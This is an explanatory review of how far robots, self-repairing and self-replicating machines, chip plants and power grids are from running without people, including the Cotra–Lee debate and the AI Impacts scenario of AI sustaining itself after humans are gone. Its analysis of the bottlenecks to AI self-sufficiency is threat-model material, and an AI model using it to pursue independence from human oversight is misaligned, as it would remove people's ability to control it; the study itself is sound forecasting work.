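Once training is over, a robot can run its policy without its trainers, so their labour does not count against its autonomy in the way a hidden operator's does. But a robot that needs new recordings for every new product still depends on people when its job changes, even if it never needs help during a shift.

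Choreography can mislead viewers too. A humanoid dancing on an empty stage may have no operator, but it is repeating movements that people prepared in advance. Tang Wenbin, the robotics executive who complained about robots' low IQ, told an industry panel in March that much of what people see is "dancing disguised as working".

### From a single action to a standing role

Working time alone does not show how much a robot can handle. A robot that loads nuts for eight hours repeats one short job hundreds of times, while one that runs a kitchen for eight hours has to decide what needs doing. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* places current robots on a scale that runs from single actions to standing roles.

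| Level | Example | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Picking up a cup and checking the grip | Routine for current robots |
| Task | Making and serving a coffee | Sunday Robotics: 99.1% success at folding laundry in homes new to the robot |
| Workflow | Breakfast for four, with shared pans and a deadline | Dyna Robotics: an hour of connected work in a laundry room |
| Standing role | Managing a household's breakfasts every day | None in an ordinary, unstructured setting without human repair |

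The companies themselves reported the results for tasks and workflows. Dyna reports that an earlier model met customers' standards 87% of the time at sites whose data it had not been trained on, so performance at a new site can be well below the best figures.

Working for longer without human help is hard partly because each added task is another chance to fail. Xiaomi has been testing a robot model in staff apartments, where it performs a sequence of more than 50 tasks in three rooms over more than 30 minutes, according to Gasgoo. If a robot succeeded at each task 98% of the time and could not recover from failures, it would complete a sequence of 50 only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per task, it would complete the sequence 95% of the time.

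A workflow also requires judgement about order and timing. If the eggs take longer than expected, a robot making breakfast may need to delay the toast or use another pan. In a standing role, the robot would also have to notice on Tuesday that the milk will run out by Thursday, remember that one child has stopped eating eggs, and keep track of such things for months.

Of the examples in the review, an autonomous materials laboratory that ran for 17 days came closest to filling a role. Other researchers later disputed whether its products were new. The laboratory was also a structured setting built for the work, and long operation does not by itself show that a system can manage changing responsibilities.

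The review, published in November 2026, found no benchmark that tests a robot in a role lasting days, or even in a workflow whose tasks share resources and deadlines. Most benchmarks cover a single episode in one room or at one table. In one of the longest, a simulated robot carries out 25 kitchen tasks over more than three hours, without the kitchen or the robot's memory being reset between tasks.

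Better tests would be expensive, because each trial could last 30 days and researchers would need many trials to estimate how often a robot fails. Someone would also have to judge how well the robot did a role, which is less clear-cut than whether a cup is on a table. Until such tests exist, the claim that a robot could run a building alone for a month will be an extrapolation from much shorter jobs.

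### Why software time horizons do not carry over

Software agents appear to be much further ahead. METR measures their progress by time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The review *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that by 2026 the best measured horizons at 50% success exceeded ten hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, while the review estimates about every four months since 2023.

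These figures may understate what the strongest models can do. In January METR had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A ten-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for ten hours. The ten hours are the time a skilled person would need, and the agent might take much more or much less. It also fails half the time at that length. If failures are equally likely at every moment of a task, the horizon at a success rate q is

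T(q) = T(50%) × ln(1/q) / ln 2.

With a 50% horizon of ten hours, this assumption gives a horizon of about three hours at 80% success and under nine minutes at 99%. The assumption is crude, but METR also measured horizons several times shorter at 80% than at 50%. A failed program may waste only computing time, so an agent that succeeds half the time can still be very useful, but a robot that failed half its jobs could leave a flooded kitchen or a blocked production line.

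Horizons also depend on the type of work. In 2025, METR researchers found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen and mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at similar rates. At that ratio, a ten-hour horizon for software tasks would correspond to 6 to 15 minutes of screen-based work. Working in a kitchen is far harder still, because a robot also lacks the exact readings, quick checks, abundant data and easy resets that help software agents.

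A robot may also take much longer than a person to do the same job. In one evaluation, a real robot worked at about a hundredth of a person's speed. At that pace, ten hours of human work would take nearly six weeks, and the robot would need hundreds of recharges and perhaps a new hand. The review therefore recommends that researchers measure a robot's job by how long it would take a person, as METR does, and report the robot's own time and the help it received separately.

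Software agents that can complete long tasks could still help robots work without people, because they might answer the calls that now go to human helpers. Suppose 80% of the 1,200 hourly calls from the fleet that succeeds 98% of the time needed only a decision, such as which of two parts to pick. Software could handle those, leaving 240 calls an hour that needed physical help. Other robots might answer them, and if those robots also failed 2% of the time, only about five calls an hour would remain for yet another robot. Almost no calls would then be left, but only if robots could do everything a human helper does, including replacing a worn-out motor.

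## Machines that repair and build machines

A robot can replace another robot's worn-out motor only if it has a new motor to fit. Something has to make that motor, and the machines that make motors wear out too. Copying an AI model takes only a computer with enough free storage. Building a second robot takes four things:

- **Parts**, such as motors, gears, bearings and chips, and the materials to make them from.
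- **Energy** to extract and shape the materials and to run the machines that do it.
- **Assembly**, which means putting every part in the right place in the right order.
- **Inspection**, because a fault that nobody catches goes into the next machine.

Von Neumann's scheme showed how a machine can pass on its own plans, but not where its parts would come from. He imagined the machine in a "sea" of spare parts, picking up one after another until it found the one it needed. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study, point out that these parts are already fairly complex. In an extreme case, a robot could "reproduce" by pushing a fuse into another robot that was otherwise complete.

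### Closure, and the part that is missing

Closure is the share of the parts, materials and energy it needs that a system of machines can supply for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath also count information, meaning the ability to control every process involved. For full closure, the system must be able to make every kind of part, and enough of them, fast enough.

A system can come very close to full closure and still die out. Suppose 1,000 robots can make everything they need except one small controller chip, which is less than 1% of each robot's mass, and 200 robots wear out each year. A store of 200 spare chips would last one year. If half the chips in the worn-out robots still worked, the remaining robots could salvage 100 a year and the store would last two years. Once it ran out, the population would shrink by a tenth each year and halve in about seven years.

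A machine that makes the chip would fill this gap but might open others, since it has parts of its own. Freitas and Gilbreath give the condition for this chain to end. If making each part requires, on average, one or more new parts, the list grows for ever. If the average, r, is below one, a list that starts with N parts ends at

N / (1 − r).

A list of 1,000 parts would grow to 2,000 if r were 0.5, and to 10,000 if r were 0.9. The chain can end, because the world's factories together already make all the machines they use. Freitas and Gilbreath did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

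### Building faster than things wear out

Machines with full closure also have to build faster than they break down. If they add a fraction a of their mass each year and lose a fraction d, their total mass grows at a yearly rate of a − d.

With a = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the stock grows at 30% a year and doubles in about 2.3 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.3). With a = 0.15 and the same losses, it shrinks at 5% a year and halves in about 14 years. Only what the machines build without people or imported parts counts towards a.

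The loss rate, d, is roughly one divided by the average working life in years, so d = 0.2 corresponds to machines that last five years. If they lasted ten years, d would fall to 0.1, and the stock would grow by 5% a year instead of shrinking. Some parts wear out much faster. Robot hands last 30 to 62 days at the warehouse rate of use, so machines would have to make 6 to 12 new hands a year for every hand at work.

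Repair lowers d, because a new motor can save the rest of the robot.

### Robots that service robots

In 2019 researchers at the University of Tokyo taught a robot called PR2 to tighten its own screws with a screwdriver. According to IEEE, the engineers' association, they gave the robot design data with the position of every screw. It could not directly detect a loose screw, but it could notice that its pose did not match its digital model, or check its screws from time to time. Roberts (2023) notes in *Our future could be full of undying, self-repairing robots* that this works only for parts the robot can do without during the repair.

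A second robot removes that limit. *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024) describes a pair of arms with a learned policy that fits a replacement finger to a robot. People demonstrated the job by teleoperation, and the policy learned to pick up the finger, turn it the right way round and use the idle arm's camera to see the slot better. It often tried again after a miss, but it failed from starting positions rare in the demonstrations, such as a finger lying upside down. New Atlas' *AI-powered robots can now autonomously repair other bots* is accurate about the fitting, but people chose the job and taught it to the robot.

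Broken machines are harder to work on than new ones because they no longer match their drawings. eWeek's *KIT Robot Adapts Mid-Task to Disassemble Broken Machines* describes a system, presented in June 2026 and tested on three products, that starts with a product's design data and revises its plan when a part is stuck or missing. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026) presents a system that still includes teleoperation, in which two arms take apart industrial control electronics, using sensors to detect force and check their progress.

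A robot can sometimes manage without a spare part. A team at Harbin Institute of Technology developed a way for a modular robot, which is built from many similar units, to rearrange itself after a joint fails. Software searches for the arrangement that lets the robot handle objects best. This suits machines in orbit, where spares are scarce, but it doesn't repair the joint, so repeated failures would eventually leave too few working parts to rearrange.

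None of these systems covers the whole job, from noticing a fault and finding a spare to testing the repaired machine.

### Machines that put together their own copies

In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and two colleagues described in *Nature* a robot made of four identical cubes that built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. It bent over, picked up cubes with electromagnets and stacked them. Nobody steered it, but people placed new cubes at fixed feeding points, and each cube already contained its motor and electronics.

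The engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing the RepRap, a 3D printer, at the University of Bath in the same year. Unlike the cubes, it can make some of the parts for a copy of itself, which it prints in plastic. The first version could make roughly half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, electronics and steel rods, and they also put the new printer together, because the RepRap could not assemble a copy as the cubes could.

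Lipson's later group at Columbia University built robots that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) gives the process its name and sets two rules for it. The only machines that may help are robots made of the same parts, and the only supplies allowed are energy and ready-made robot parts.

Each module is a motorised bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and has magnetic connectors at both ends. Three bars joined into a triangle and three others into a star. The two shapes merged, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar to use as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope. In another experiment, the robot dropped a "dead" bar and picked up a replacement.

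A person controlled the bars from a keyboard throughout. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, the flat shape formed 44% of the time and the tetrahedron never formed. Wyder and colleagues also had a finished robot lift flat pieces into a new tetrahedron. They needed 61 trials to explore the set-up. After their last change, the method worked three times in ten. Low batteries, lost Wi-Fi connections and operator mistakes caused many of the failures.

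The group's newest robots make complete copies of themselves. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a "seal" made of five identical modules, each with two joints, a battery and a small computer. The seal moved around and collected five loose modules with its magnets. These folded into a second seal while still attached to the first, and both then moved to pull apart. The parent kept all its original modules, and the offspring could turn when commanded. A three-module robot called the "trilobite" also copied itself.

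Each design succeeded in one reported demonstration. A person steered the parent robot to every module and judged by eye whether the module had attached, because no sensor confirmed it. Without a person checking, a bad connection could go unnoticed and the offspring could fall apart. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether an offspring can build a third robot.

*Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) suggests a way to measure how much of the work such a robot does. The score is the complexity of the whole machine divided by the complexity of the parts supplied, measured, for example, by counting components. The seal contains five times as many components as one of its modules, so it scores 5. A machine built from very simple blocks might score in the millions.

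One way to raise the score is therefore to start with simpler parts. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a theoretical design with 19 small machines, most made of about 120 blocks, and only eight types of block. Seven machines sort blocks, eight recycle them, and the other four make, copy and read the instructions and do the building. The paper argues that self-replication is within reach of current technology, but it doesn't describe a working machine. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) presents a real robot that crawls over a lattice and adds blocks to it. The robot's own modules are designed to join by melting solder, which would connect them both mechanically and electrically, so that one robot might eventually assemble others.

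### Robots on the robot assembly line

Commercial factories mass-produce far more capable robots than these. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou that can make more than 10,000 humanoids a year, one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). The company's wheeled Cruzr robots unstack, load and carry parts alongside human staff.

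Other machines do some of the assembly. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that automated stations drive more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners and record how tightly each is fastened. Finished robots then undergo over four hours of joint, walking and carrying tests, followed by a visual inspection. As of mid-September, the only evidence for the ten-minute pace was a simulation and the plant's very recent start-up. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, so the plant's capacity is more than five times the company's recent sales.

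XPENG (2026), a Chinese carmaker, says it has automated more than 80% of the core processes on its new production line for humanoid robots. That figure covers only the steps on one line. It is little evidence of closure, a system's ability to make all its own parts and materials, because the motors, chips and metal may still come from elsewhere. Electrek's *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls* (2026) reports that XPENG had not yet delivered a robot to a paying customer.

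Humanoids have so far mostly moved things. The American company Figure plans to have its humanoids assemble key components as well as carry materials. Its factory reached a rate of one robot an hour in April, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* (2026). Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) reports that Hyundai expects its Atlas humanoids to start by putting car parts in order in 2028 and to assemble components by 2030. Speed is also an obstacle. UBTECH said in January that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*.

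A slow robot could still contribute to growth if it worked long hours and lasted for years. But if suppliers stopped sending motors to the Liuzhou plant, the line would stop within days or weeks, no matter how many robots were carrying boxes.

### NASA's factory on the Moon

The fullest design for a self-reproducing factory is still the one in the 1980 NASA study. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon that would build another 100 tons of its own machinery every working year, using only lunar soil and sunlight. The seed would spread into a disc about 120 metres across. Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates:

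| Part of the seed | Mass in tons |
|---|---|
| Robots that melt soil into paving | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Making parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| Warehouse and transport vehicles | 2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Roof of solar cells | 22 |
| Total | 63–146 |

Mining robots would dig soil and carry it to the chemical plant, which would separate it into usable materials. Furnaces, moulds and lasers would turn these into parts. Assembly robots would fit the parts together and test the results, and the mobile robots would install them or use them for repairs. The seed would need about 1.7 megawatts of power.

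Earlier studies of industry in space had estimated closure of 90 to 96%. The remaining 4 to 10% would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the NASA team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, and included a seven-ton chip plant in its design. The design still allowed people on Earth to run the factory remotely.

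The last few per cent of the material require processing much more soil because some elements are rare on the Moon. A factory that used all 84 elements found in American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil for every kilogram it built. The team's design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less would provide 90% of the material. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore concluded that importing 5 to 10% of the material from Earth might be more economical.

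If each factory built one copy a year, a single seed factory would become 512 in ten working years, or twenty calendar years in the study. This assumes that nothing wears out. If 20% of the factories were lost each year, the number would grow by a factor of 1.8 a year instead of 2 and reach only about 198.

The design was a proof of principle, and Freitas and Gilbreath call its figures crude estimates. The team argued that the factory could make all its own parts, but did not list every screw and spring, as a rigorous demonstration would require. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes a less demanding start. About 12 tons of equipment would land on the Moon over some 20 years. At first it would make only some of its own parts and run by remote control from Earth, but it would gradually become self-sufficient. Depending on how fast it developed, the industry would end up with between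 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, and 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots.

### Why cells can do it

Bacteria already copy themselves, as the lunar factory was supposed to do, and some can double in under half an hour. *Catalytic Buffering for Optimal Scheduling of Self-Replication* (2014) describes a cell as a factory whose products are its own machines. Once all the machines have done their work, the cell has at least two of each.

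Cells can make all their own parts partly because they need few kinds of building block. They make most of their working parts from about 20 amino acids, which a single type of machine, the ribosome, links together. Ribosomes also make their own proteins. Many parts then assemble themselves. In bacteria, for example, the machine that reads genes forms from five proteins. All of this happens in water at moderate temperatures. By contrast, an electric motor needs copper wire, magnets, steel and insulation, and each of these requires its own furnaces and tools.

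Cells also don't have to build a copy from inert parts, because each new cell inherits working machinery. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* contrasts von Neumann's machine, which constructs a separate body, with a cell that grows and divides.

Living material can also reproduce in new ways. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported that swimming clusters of frog cells could push loose cells into piles, some of which developed into new swimming clusters. The lineages usually stopped after a generation or two, but a starting shape found by computer search allowed about four. The clusters did not make the loose cells, which the researchers supplied.

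Engineers could try to adapt living cells, or combine them with artificial parts, instead of trying to achieve closure from scratch. Opinions differ on how soon this might produce something useful to machines. Optimists argue that cells prove small, complete replicators are possible, and that AI could speed up the design of such replicators. The main reason for doubt is that each new function has to work inside a cell that people only partly understand, and any component the cell cannot make has to come from outside, which leaves closure incomplete.

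Forecasts for machines in general are also uncertain. Yamakawa asked several language models to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, spare parts and self-replication. He concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though much less with human help. The ratings reflect the models' training data, which dates from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of when AI could become self-sufficient.

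Even an excellent biological replicator would solve only part of the problem for today's AI. Cells could perhaps supply fuel, plastics or simple materials, but they don't make the silicon chips that today's models run on, and those chips would still have to be replaced when they failed.

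## Keeping power, chips and factories running without people

A graphics chip in a data centre lasts about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might*. AI systems running without human suppliers would therefore need a source of new chips within a few years and a constant supply of electricity.

AI systems that could keep power, chips and factories running without people would be self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra's test, in Planned Obsolescence, is whether the systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Running for a few years on stored chips would not be enough. The systems would eventually have to find new sources of energy and raw materials, and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

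The test depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A model might be able to direct robots that repair power lines, but if human crews still did the repairs, there would be too few robots when they were needed. Cotra thinks the gap between capability and adoption would be short. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of having the technology.

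### From quartz to a working model

If self-sufficient AI ran on hardware like today's, machines would have to operate every link in this chain:

1. Mines dig up quartz, and refineries turn it into very pure silicon.
2. Furnaces grow the silicon into a single crystal, often 30 centimetres across and a metre or more long. Saws slice it into thin wafers.
3. Lithography machines shine a pattern of light onto a coating on each wafer. Washing removes the parts that the light has weakened, and chemicals treat the silicon underneath. The cycle repeats with new patterns until the layers form transistors and wires.
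4. Packaging plants cut the wafers into chips and add the connections that carry power and signals.
5. Data centres house the chips, cool them and link them together.
6. Power stations and a grid supply the electricity.
7. Ships, trains and lorries carry materials and parts from one link to the next.
8. Robots dig, build, load and repair at every stage, and need factories and spare parts of their own.

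The details of the crystal and the coating come from the University of Illinois' *AI Hardware*. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map, traces the chain through 13 countries and more than 60 companies.

Chip production and power supply also depend on each other. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses nearly 10% of Taiwan's electricity, according to Focus Taiwan, and power grids rely on chips in their control equipment. A long failure in one could stop the other. For a while, AI systems could fit more copies of themselves on the same chips by making models smaller, but Cotra expects those gains to run out.

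### What people still do in a chip plant

Machines do most of the production in a modern chip plant, but people do most of the upkeep. According to TSMC's 2025 annual report, an automated system carries wafers around its plants, AI software helps decide which machine handles which batch, and other programs look for defects and failing equipment. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* reports that people are barely present in the newest cleanrooms. STMicroelectronics plans to use more than 100 humanoid robots over the next few years, partly to handle wafers in plants built before automated wafer-carrying systems existed. TSMC still employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*, though many work in research and offices.

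Chipmaking tools need preventive maintenance, in which technicians inspect, clean, replace and recalibrate parts before they fail. *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, by Shim, describes an April 2026 study by SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association. The study found that technicians still do much of this work by hand, and that more than 97% of the arrangements for moving and packing components were not designed for robots. A robot that could fit a new part might therefore be unable to unpack it.

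The study drew on a survey of 79 people from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* reports that they expected automating preventive maintenance to take 8.23 years on average, and that about half said ten years. The survey was done in the summer of 2025, so the average estimate falls in late 2033. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* describes current efforts as isolated pilot projects.

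SEMI blames the delay on a lack of common standards, not on the technology. SEMI develops such standards, so it has an interest in that explanation, but each manufacturer's tools do have their own layout, part labels and data formats, and a robot has to handle all of them. More capable AI might partly get round this by reading an unfamiliar manual and working out how to open the machine, as a technician would.

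Samsung hopes to move faster. Saleem reports in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage*, citing the Korean outlet ET News, that about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, have joined a system for sharing live data from its plants. Suppliers can use the data to diagnose faults that used to require a visit, but a person or machine still has to replace the faulty part.

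### What people still do on the power grid

A power grid already handles its fastest events without people. Generators adjust their output automatically when supply and demand stop matching, and protective switches cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Wind and solar farms can run for days with nobody on site.

People plan which power stations will run, and they do nearly all the physical work. Crews replace failed transformers, mend lines after storms and cut back trees. Coal and gas plants need a steady supply of fuel. A nuclear plant can run for 18 months to two years between refuellings, but each refuelling typically involves hundreds of extra workers. AI Impacts adds that a grid has many parts that can break, and someone has to make the replacements as well as fit them.

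A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could run without fuel or most of the grid. The panels might last 25 years or more. The inverters, which convert the panels' current into the form that most equipment uses, typically last 10 to 15 years, and the batteries wear out too. Such a site would need few urgent repairs, but it would still depend on factories elsewhere for replacements.

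It is hard to say how close machines are to taking over all this work. In the discussion with Lee, Cotra proposed a research project to find out. It would list every step in producing AI, including power generation, and record what people and robots each do.

### Three thresholds for doing without people

A sector can be heavily automated and still produce nothing without people. Cotra gives the example of farming in another post for Planned Obsolescence. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall to zero without farmers, because tractors and harvesters do not run a farm by themselves.

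She defines three thresholds:

- **Adequacy**: machines alone can produce something, however slowly.
- **Parity**: removing the AI systems would cut output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy**: removing the people would raise output.

Suppose people and AI together make 1,000 chips a day at a plant. The plant reaches adequacy once the AI can make even ten a day alone. It has passed parity if the AI improves until the plant would make 400 a day without people and 300 without AI. It has reached supremacy if it would make 1,050 a day without people. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a person has nothing useful to add to a chess program's play.

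A chip plant making ten chips a day could make AI self-sufficient only if other sectors could supply its wafers, chemicals, electricity and spare parts without people, and if the whole chain could replace its machines faster than they wore out.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip plants to power stations. She believes a research effort left entirely to AI agents today would stall within weeks, but she thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and will probably reach it in the next couple of years. She expects parity about two years after that and supremacy a year later. The resulting systems could learn mining or chipmaking from far less data than today's models need, so AI production would then depend mainly on building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

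AI companies would be unlikely to notice when AI agents first became adequate to carry on research without people, because nobody would hand a whole laboratory over to agents that could barely make progress. The same point in production would probably go unnoticed too, because a real test would mean sending everyone home from the mines, chip plants and power stations at once.

### Asking language models for a forecast

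Yamakawa estimated in 2024 that AI would take more than a century to become fully independent of humans. He based the estimate on language models' ratings of 21 technologies. He developed the list, which ranges from energy supply to ethical judgement, with ChatGPT.

The models rated the difficulty of each technology from 1 (solvable within months or a few years) to 5 (might take more than a century). They gave separate ratings for machines with people on hand, with only remote help, alone on Earth and alone in space.

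In four of the five runs, the difficulty ratings rose as human help fell. For machines alone on Earth, two of those four runs put many of the technologies a century or more away. The other two implied several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics. In the fifth run, Google's Gemini reversed the order and rated independence in space as easiest, although it had agreed with the other models in an earlier run.

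A method that can give opposite answers from the same model is weak evidence. The agreement among the other runs also means little, because all five used only two families of models, trained on much of the same text. One model's knowledge stopped in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The dates came from Yamakawa's scale, not a calculation, so a score of 5 that meant "very hard" would count as a prediction of a century. Yamakawa advises against trusting the predictions much, though he notes that human forecasts often lack clear reasoning too.

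The estimate of a century also assumes that machines must develop the technologies by themselves, whereas Cotra expects people to build much of the automation first. With full human support, the ratings suggest it would take several decades.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and wrote in January 2026 that it might arrive within five. Lee expects it much later. In their June 2026 debate, his median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen. Their disagreement over whether minds or bodies limit robots explains only part of this gap.

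Lee's caution comes from watching simpler robots spread slowly. Six years earlier he had visited a university where Starship, a delivery company, used small wheeled robots to bring people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere. He suspects that reliability problems, maintenance work and thin profits have held them back. After someone builds a robot with human-level abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to put 100 million or a billion reliable, affordable ones to work.

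#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have learned on the job but not put into words. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

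Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs is profitable. She adds that AI systems may also become good enough learners to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first reply has some support. TSMC says its staff registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, so a chipmaker can record a great deal of what its workers know. But the Korean study found that maintenance still depends heavily on operators' experience, and that workers record much of it by hand. Her second reply faces a time limit if the people are already gone, because the existing chips would age while machines relearned chipmaking, and would fail before a process that took decades was finished.

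#### Scattered, unusual jobs

Lee also points to work such as logging, climbing poles to replace cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. He argues that a robot may do 99% of a job, but a person has to be on site for the other 1%, even if the site is a mine in Chile that supplies something essential.

Collier, their interviewer, raised the related problem that AI needs thousands of components from suppliers, many of whom have less reason to automate than a chipmaker does.

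Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but models learned to code, converse and write essays all at once when companies trained them on a very broad range of text. She thinks robots will learn physical work the same way. Her comparison is plausible, but those models had a huge supply of existing text to learn from, whereas few recordings exist of people connecting cables in crawl spaces. The best general model in the RobotWorld tests completed only 19% of its tasks.

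#### Whether profit will finish the job

Cotra argues that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, so any way to build and staff new plants faster will be very profitable. Lee doubts that labour is the bottleneck. He thinks chipmakers have already automated most routine tasks, and that the remaining workers are there mainly to fix machines when needed.

Chipmakers have reasons to want fewer workers. Samsung's memory-chip staff stand to receive bonuses of about $400,000 each for 2026, according to Saleem. TSMC's chief, C.C. Wei, worries that Taiwan's low birth rate will leave too few engineers and technicians, Focus Taiwan reports.

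These incentives favour having fewer people, but not necessarily none. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with cheap, specialised machines and hire someone to do the rest, because a robot able to do everything would cost more. That would make business sense, but the chain would still stop if the people vanished. This may be his best argument, since self-sufficiency requires automating the last 1% too.

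Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, as evidence that he was wrong. Cotra's warning sign would be any kind of machine taking over more of the chain. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks developing it could take decades.

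### How long it would take to build enough robots

Lee's lower figure of 100 million robots can be turned into a rough timetable. If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, the total built after n years is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1).

The last column of the table assumes that each robot lasts two years.

| Year | Built that year | Total built | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
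| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 160,000 | 310,000 | 240,000 |
| 10 | 5.1 million | 10.2 million | 7.7 million |
| 13 | 41.0 million | 81.9 million | 61.4 million |
| 14 | 81.9 million | 163.8 million | 122.9 million |

The total passes 100 million in the 14th year. Keeping 100 million robots at work would then take 50 million replacements a year if each robot lasted two years, or 10 million if each lasted ten. The robots would also need 1.2 to 2.4 billion replacement hands a year, assuming each has two hands that wear out at the warehouse rate.

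Actual production is ahead of this timetable. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipped, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100. Their full-year projections are more than 50,000 and 60,000, respectively.

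If robot output is 50,000 in 2026 and doubles every year, the total built will pass 100 million in 2036. If AI needed only 5 million robots, it would have them in 2032. That is a twentieth as many robots but only four years sooner, so the date depends much more on whether output keeps doubling.

IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, fewer than the 800,000 that doubling from 50,000 would give. Much of the present demand also has little to do with useful work. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, perhaps because it counts entertainment in places such as shopping centres as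 commercial.

Parts could also run short. A motor spins fast but with little turning force, so most large robot joints need a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for force. Denain and Rivière estimate that a typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, one of the main types, and that the world makes about 3 million of them a year. Even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Fifty million replacements would take about 300 million reducers, a hundred times the current annual output.

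Reducer makers can expand because reducers don't require a cleanroom or the precision of a chip. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became useful enough for demand to soar at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. At 10 million a year, the robot population could reach at most 20 million if each robot lasted two years, or 100 million if each lasted ten.

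People would still build and run the factories in this scenario. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 staff. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers what would happen if robots replaced all human labour in industry. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, and von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow. He calculates that physical output could double roughly every year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build factories.

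Today's economy grows far more slowly than an automated one could, partly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. Extra factories are also of little use without extra workers, but an automated economy could build robots to do the work. Growth would still start slowly, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

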